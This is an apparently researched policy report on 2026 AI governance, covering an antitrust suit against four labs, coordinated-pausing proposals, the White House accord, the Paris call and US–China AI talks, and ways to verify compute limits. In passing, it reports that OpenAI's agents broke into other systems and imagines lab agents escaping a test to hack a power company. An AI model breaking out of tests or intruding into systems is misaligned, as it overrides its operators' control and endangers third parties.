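On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs date the alleged agreement mainly to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay, and trace its beginnings to the employees' July statement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

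The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). But they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

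Praise for an essay is weak evidence that companies have agreed to slow down. Altman promised to let evaluators in, which each company can do alone, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all.

The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that they lost anything. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which Judge Rita Lin dismissed claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. Subscribers would face a similar question about whether they would otherwise have had better AI models. But even a weak lawsuit costs money to defend, and the threat of one could discourage legal cooperation.

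### Five kinds of cooperation

Holland & Knight and an analysis of safety cooperation published on the legal site Mondaq both distinguish joint work on safety from joint decisions about products. The following list uses that distinction to rank five kinds of cooperation by risk, but it doesn't predict what a court would decide.

| Cooperation | Example | What each lab still decides alone | Legal risk |
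|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Labs warn each other about an attack or a flaw | Everything about its products | Low |
| Common tests | Labs all use the same test for help with biological weapons | What to do about the result | Low, if any developer can use the tests |
| Common release standards | No lab releases a model that fails the test | When to train, and when to release a model that passes | Moderate, and higher if the standard shuts out rivals |
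| Agreed delays | Every lab waits 90 days before using a new model to build the next | How to train, but not when to use the result | High |
| Agreed limits on training | No lab trains with more than a set amount of computing power | Little that affects its speed | Highest |

In the first two rows, labs share facts about a danger and each then makes its own decisions. From the third row on, they make some of those decisions together. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow development collectively with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Either agreement might delay the next model by three months, but a court would treat the two very differently.

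Even the cooperation in the first row draws antitrust scrutiny. In April 2026, after news that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying of their models, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division told Semafor that the division monitored this kind of cooperation (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

The legal risk is highest for the kinds of cooperation that would do most to slow a race. Sharing a warning about a hacker leaves the payoff from racing alone at 5, while agreeing to limit training could reduce it. A private limit would also be hard to enforce, because courts do not enforce illegal contracts and a lab could not sue a partner that secretly trained a larger model.

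Checking whether rivals keep to such a limit could also raise legal problems. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on each firm learning quickly whether its rival has sped up. But the Mondaq analysis places training investment and release timing among the subjects that come close to what competition law prohibits.

An intermediary can add to the risk. The Legal 500 reports that a federal appeals court recently revived a claim that casino hotels in Atlantic City had fixed room rates through shared software. The court relied partly on the allegation that each hotel knew its competitors were supplying private data. METR has staff or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it passed each company's training schedule to the other, plaintiffs could make a similar argument. If it reported only whether a lab had kept to a limit, it would reveal much less, but this would not make an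 unlawful limit lawful.

### Coordinated pausing

In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined this conflict in several proposals for cooperation between AI companies, including OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI. They found tensions with competition law but thought companies could reduce them through careful design. OpenAI's pledge is a difficult case because OpenAI would leave the race and help the leader, which would give customers one fewer choice, much as a merger would.

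Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett developed a more detailed plan in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would study the danger, add precautions and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of this plan, which differ in their legal risk:

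- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public. This carries the least risk of the three voluntary versions, because there is no agreement.
- Developers agree with one another to pause. This is the plainest example of a joint restriction.
- One auditor tests every developer's models, and all of them agree to pause if any model fails. The auditor makes cheating harder, but the developers have still agreed to stop together.
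- The law requires developers to test and pause. They then obey a government instead of an agreement with competitors.

The voluntary version with the least legal risk is also the easiest to abandon. A lab can pause on its own without legal clearance, but nothing stops its rivals from continuing. Alaga and Schuett named antitrust law as an obstacle to their plan.

### What companies can already do

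A company that wants to know whether a plan is legal can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for antitrust, gives similar advisory opinions. Neither the letters nor the opinions bind a court. A letter approving common tests might persuade a judge, but subscribers or a state attorney general could still sue.

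In their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, the two agencies gave companies the more general reassurance that properly designed exchanges of technical information about threats are unlikely to break the law. A lab could therefore tell a rival how an attacker had got into its systems. The statement does not give the same reassurance about output or strategic plans, so it is little help to labs that want to agree on a release date.

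The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures stronger protection. Courts must judge the ventures it covers by the rule of reason, and members that notify the government in time pay only actual damages, so the $900 million in the earlier example would fall to $300 million. A joint safety laboratory could qualify. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a limit on training would, and Holland & Knight describes the protection as partial.

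Government-led talks are the remaining way for rivals to slow down together. Companies may lawfully ask officials to make a rule, but an official's presence does not make a private agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that government employees had known about and approved of their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval did not give the companies immunity, because Congress had specified how they could obtain immunity.

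General guidance is also missing. In December 2024, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for low-risk projects. The agencies sought comments on a replacement in 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). One proposal would protect research collaborations with a market share of up to 25 per cent. The leading labs together would probably exceed that, and an agreement without them would not slow the race.

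### Europe's version of the problem

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in connection with pricing software, that coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information can be enough, even without a formal agreement. The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks labs may be able to discuss common safety standards if these do not stop other companies from entering the market or growing.

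European companies mostly have to assess for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify it. Amodei wanted a US waiver, but "Europe has nobody to ask", as Constantin (2026) puts it in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. A European Commission spokesman knew of no approach from Anthropic about its proposal, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*.

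The Commission has already punished rivals for limiting technical progress. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. In that case, bystanders would have been better off if the companies had competed. Perlman (2026) reports in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* that Europe's top antitrust enforcer sees competition as a protection in AI as well. That is plausible when companies compete to be safer, but less so when they compete by skipping tests.

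### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wanted the government to mediate between labs "or at least enable" their discussions by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. He said OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, the Indian Express reported. He cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

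These positions conflict less than they seem to. Lehane was defending talks about danger, which belong near the top of the table. Amodei's plan also considered joint limits on computing power and on using AI to improve AI, which belong at the bottom. A company could need a waiver for those limits even if it needs none for the talks.

A waiver from an agency might not be enough to protect labs that agree to delay together. According to the Mondaq analysis, agencies can explain how they interpret an exemption but cannot create a new one. Subscribers could still sue over a joint delay even if the FTC promised not to, so only Congress could reliably protect the labs from all such suits.

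FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells", because the regulation could keep out challengers while the exemption let incumbents cooperate. In a post that WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes, President Trump made almost the opposite complaint. He doubted that leaders of an industry had ever asked for rules that could bankrupt them.

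The Justice Department was more open. Stanley Woodward, who was overseeing its antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern and was considering an update of the 2014 statement. In mid-September he said that no company had asked for one. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That is a much larger request than Amodei's narrow waiver. The approaches may have come after Woodward spoke. Senators had also sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

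Two former antitrust officials thought existing law was adequate. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, argued that the law already covers dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same period, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and that companies do not need to coordinate to sell safe products.

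Kanter is right that a lab can test its own product without a rival's help, but the lab cannot make its rivals wait. Khan's argument is limited because no lawsuit can recover more than a company owns. Neither point shows that an exemption is the right remedy, since a law requiring every lab to wait would solve the same problem without a private agreement.

Experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November mostly opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought that weighing safety against competition was beyond the agencies' expertise and might conflict with the engineers' case. The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, but it covers how prosecutors judge a company's own compliance programme, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). It does not set out what rivals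 may agree to do. Several bills in Congress would have required audits or allowed the government to stop dangerous development, but none had become law when Tam reviewed them in *United States* in the autumn.

### Does a slower pace protect the leaders?

Mistral and other European companies accused their US rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules behind a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

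Apart from Hanley and Rao, these critics compete with the companies they accuse, but there is precedent for their concern. One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Even a standard set in good faith can restrict competition because, as aicentral points out, a company that helps to set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses Mythos to find security flaws, also gives its members access to a model that others cannot use.

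How much a slowdown protects the leading labs depends on which labs it binds. If the leaders wait 90 days and make no other progress, a competitor four months behind that continues at its usual speed would close about three quarters of the gap. The leaders would save on training costs but give up much of their lead, so this would be a poor way to defend a monopoly.

The result changes if the limit also applies to any lab that reaches the frontier. The competitor would have to stop just as it was about to overtake, which would help keep the existing leaders in front. But if newcomers were exempt, a careless one could take the lead and undo everyone else's restraint. A speed limit that works will therefore probably protect incumbents to some extent, even if they asked for it out of concern for the public.

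Several design features would make the charge easier to answer:

- A public body sets the limit and publishes its reasons. Companies can give evidence, but they have no vote.
- The threshold depends on what a model can do, so it is the same for an old company and a new one. The cost of audits can still depend on a company's revenue and resources, as in the Frontier Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the House in July.
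- Every developer can use the tests on equal terms and appeal against the result.
- Labs do not exchange prices, customer information or release plans. Evaluators see what they need and tell rivals only whether each lab has kept to the limit.
- The limit ends on a set date unless the public body finds that the danger remains. Until then, labs use the computing power they save for safety research or for customers, so that they do not profit simply by spending less.

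The last feature matters most for collective benefit, because it gives the public something in return for waiting. A private agreement under a waiver would have these protections only if the government made them a condition. Amodei's November proposal for a legal speed limit comes closer than his September request, because competitors would not have to negotiate the limit among themselves.

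## September to December 2026: the White House accord, the Paris call and US–China talks

A legal speed limit on AI development needs a government willing to set one. Between September and December 2026, governments took part in three new agreements on advanced AI: one with American companies, one among several countries and companies, and one between the United States and China.

| | White House accord | Paris call | US–China arrangement |
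|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September, with deadlines added on 3 December | November | 25 September, with further talks in Shenzhen on 19 November |
| Parties | President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere | The two governments |
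| Duties | Controls on models, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Some independent testing, early warnings, shutdown of systems that go wrong, and disclosure of risks | Talks on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Who checks | An auditor that each company hires | Independent testers, with no common inspector announced | Nobody |
| Penalty | None | None announced | None |
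| Notable absentees | Microsoft and all Chinese and European developers | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Every other country |

### The White House accord

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers today's models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It must also keep them from breaking into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure any problems are fixed.

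The auditor therefore reports to the company it audits. Rivals learn nothing from this reporting chain about whether the company is being careful, so it does little for trust between labs. The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes them as self-regulation. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Until then, a company could openly drop out without breaking any law, though it might face a deception case if it lied to the public about its audits.

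The accord had no timetable at first. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and met the six companies on 3 December. CNA (2026) lists the dates they settled on:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

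A company can meet the December deadline for an auditor by signing a contract, and the auditor will start a month before the minimum standards are due. OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside evaluators, so the other four companies have more to do to meet the deadline. Still, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The dates also let outsiders say when a company is late, which they could not do with many of the voluntary pledges of 2023.

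### The Paris call

The Paris call for AI safety and security includes foreign governments and some of the American companies' smaller rivals. According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, warn others early about dangers and shut down systems that go wrong. They will also disclose what their frontier models can do, where they fail and what risks they carry, and will develop and follow common technical standards.

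Mistral and Cohere signed the Paris call, although Mistral and a co-founder of Cohere had criticised the leading labs' plans to slow down together. They therefore seem to have objected to a slowdown led by the largest labs rather than to shared safety duties in general. That is encouraging for common standards, but the duties in the call would burden a smaller company much less than a limit on training would.

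The duty to shut down a system is the most likely to interrupt a company's work, but it applies after something has gone wrong, and a company could switch off a faulty product while training the next one. It also works only for systems the developer still controls, which excludes other people's copies of Mistral's downloadable models.

Early warnings could do more for cooperation, because labs that learn of the same near miss are more likely to agree about the danger. But Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed when BetaKit reported on the call. BetaKit also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The declaration remains open to new signatures.

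### A dialogue and an incident channel

China and the United States announced two AI measures at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's list of eight points of agreement, includes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House described the same measures. It said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence.

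Stan (2026) observes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

The channel could still be useful. Suppose agents from an American lab escape a test and break into a Chinese power company. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A prompt call from Washington could prevent that, if Beijing believed it. But the channel would not reveal a secret training project, because a government hiding one would not report it.

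Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims more fully on 10 November, saying the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. This could help them agree on which abilities are dangerous, which they would need to do before negotiating a limit.

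The White House also limited the scope of the talks. Its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with that position.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. A Bulgarian report, 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, says Trump called for wider cooperation in several fields, including AI.

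The American account was more specific. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He presented this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

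The two accounts are compatible, but Xi's general statement about human control does not confirm Bessent's version. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks contained the military agreement. Without a text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless states define which decisions people must make. A person who approves every recommendation within seconds is technically involved, and an outsider could hardly tell this from real judgment.

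The summit did not ease the contest over chips. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. China did not mention the subject in its account of the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

### Why none of the agreements limits speed

A company could keep every promise in the accord and the Paris call and still train its next model as fast as possible. In the two-lab game, a lab would still score 5 by racing while the other slowed, and 4 if both slowed. The new controls might cause delays when they uncover a fault, as in September, when OpenAI stopped for 11 days to repair weaknesses in its own systems. But each company would decide for itself whether to stop and for how long.

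The US government did not intend its agreement with China to slow the race either. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs had to keep their lead. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins". The trade scholar Cui Fan told the newspaper that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

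Xi's position leaves slightly more room for cooperation. In September he said the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). That is an argument against American chip controls as much as an offer of restraint, and he proposed no limit on China's own development.

Some Americans want to limit AI development. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. After the Shenzhen summit, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party had just won both chambers. However, an American law would not bind China, and a treaty would have to give each country some way to check that the other was complying.

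### What a limit would have to measure

Governments can't inspect capability directly, so most proposals for a limit start from computing power. The American state laws already use a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. A rough estimate shows what a hidden training run of that size would involve.

Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026, can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the number format commonly used for training. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site draws 45 megawatts, as much as a small town.

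A cheater could make the project harder to find by going more slowly. The same run would need only 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts if it were spread over a year. This partly defeats the purpose of cheating, because a year-long run is a poor way to get ahead. Better algorithms are a bigger problem. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, after two years a 90-day run would need about 3,600 chips instead of 32,000. The limit would have to fall to match, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

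Computing power is also a poor measure for some limits. Amodei's proposal that a company wait before using a new model to build the next one would restrict how the model is used. A chip does much the same work whether it runs the model for a customer or for the company's researchers, so checking that the company had waited would require access to its records or staff.

### Chips and data centres

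Satellites can find a large data centre under construction, and heat or power use may show when it is running. But they cannot show what the chips are computing, and a small site inside an ordinary industrial building may not stand out.

Governments could also keep a register of chips. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so the register could start at those factories and follow each chip to its owner. It would show how much computing power each country had declared and where it was, but it would miss chips that had already disappeared. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the think tank Center for a New American Security estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). If a quarter of those 140,000 chips matched the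 H200, they would be enough for the 90-day run.

A register would also need China to open its own chip factories to it. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply. American export controls may slow these companies, but the controls also push Chinese developers towards hardware that American companies don't make or host and that Washington knows less about.

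The chips could supply better evidence. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a method in which a chip occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer later reports how the model was trained, and an inspector repeats small parts of that training to check whether the fingerprints match. If a developer had run a forbidden project on a declared chip, it would have to explain a fingerprint that matched none of its declared work.

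Inspectors would only need to check a sample. If a secret run used 1 per cent of the registered chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. That chance would fall to 26 per cent if the run used 0.1 per cent of the chips. Both figures hold only if the owner cannot tamper with the chips or swap them before the inspection. Sampling registered chips also cannot detect a run on unregistered ones.

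### Inspectors

An inspector inside a data centre can see what a satellite can't, such as how the chips are connected, what the operating logs contain and whether a machine is training a model or serving customers. Inspectors could also install monitoring devices and check them for tampering.

The same access can reveal secrets, as in other kinds of arms control. An American inspector who could read a Chinese lab's code might take home methods that helped American companies, and a Chinese inspector might do the same in an American lab. Even Anthropic, which invited METR in, withheld its models' architecture. Rival states would probably need equipment that both had examined and that revealed only limited information, such as whether any run had exceeded the limit.

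Inspectors who visit only declared sites may also miss violations. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. An AI agreement would therefore need to let inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice, but a government might refuse this for military bases, where a secret project would be easiest to hide.

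If inspectors came every 90 days and could detect only work in progress, a lab could finish a 90-day run between two visits. With the leading labs so close together, 90 undetected days could equal most of a lead. Continuous monitoring, or records that a lab could not erase, would reduce the advantage of hidden progress that Fudenberg and Koh found between firms.

### Reports from insiders

Employees can reveal an undeclared site and may know its purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, gives them a large role. It sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate devices attached to the chips. The other three depend on people and include whistleblower programmes.

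The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. If 200 people work on a secret project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent. Automated research may weaken this check, because a project whose AI writes most of the code needs fewer engineers. These figures assume that each person decides independently, although a credible threat of prison could silence all of them.

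Existing whistleblower laws would not help much, because an engineer in either country who told the other government about a secret national project could be prosecuted for espionage. A treaty would have to create a body that employees could lawfully contact, and perhaps offer them a safe place to live.

Reports can also be mistaken or malicious. Suppose the chance that a rival is cheating is 10 per cent, and that insiders would report cheating 60 per cent of the time if it were happening and 5 per cent of the time if it were not. After a report, the chance of cheating rises to 57 per cent, which is a good reason to demand an inspection but a weak reason to abandon the agreement.

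### How much checking would be enough

No combination of these methods would catch every violation. Three methods that each had an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting a secret run would together miss one in eight. The real miss rate could be much higher, because an undeclared site full of unregistered chips would escape both the chip devices and routine inspections. Only a satellite, an intelligence service or an insider would be likely to find it.

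But a state may not need certainty to pause. In one example from Roussel and colleagues' model, a state prefers to pause once it is at least 48 per cent sure that an equally capable rival will do the same. Suppose it starts only 30 per cent sure, and monitoring raises no false alarms. If monitoring would catch 70 per cent of violations, a report of no violations increases the state's confidence to 59 per cent, which is enough for it to pause. If monitoring would catch only 30 per cent of violations, the same report increases its confidence to 38 per cent, and the state keeps racing.

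Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually achieve reliable verification, but many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. They warn that the tools would need safeguards, since a government able to monitor every large computer could abuse that power. The United States and China could start testing such equipment on a few hundred chips without accepting any limit. Bessent's planned exchange on testing methods would be a natural place to propose this, but he spoke of testing models, not of inspecting each other's data centres.
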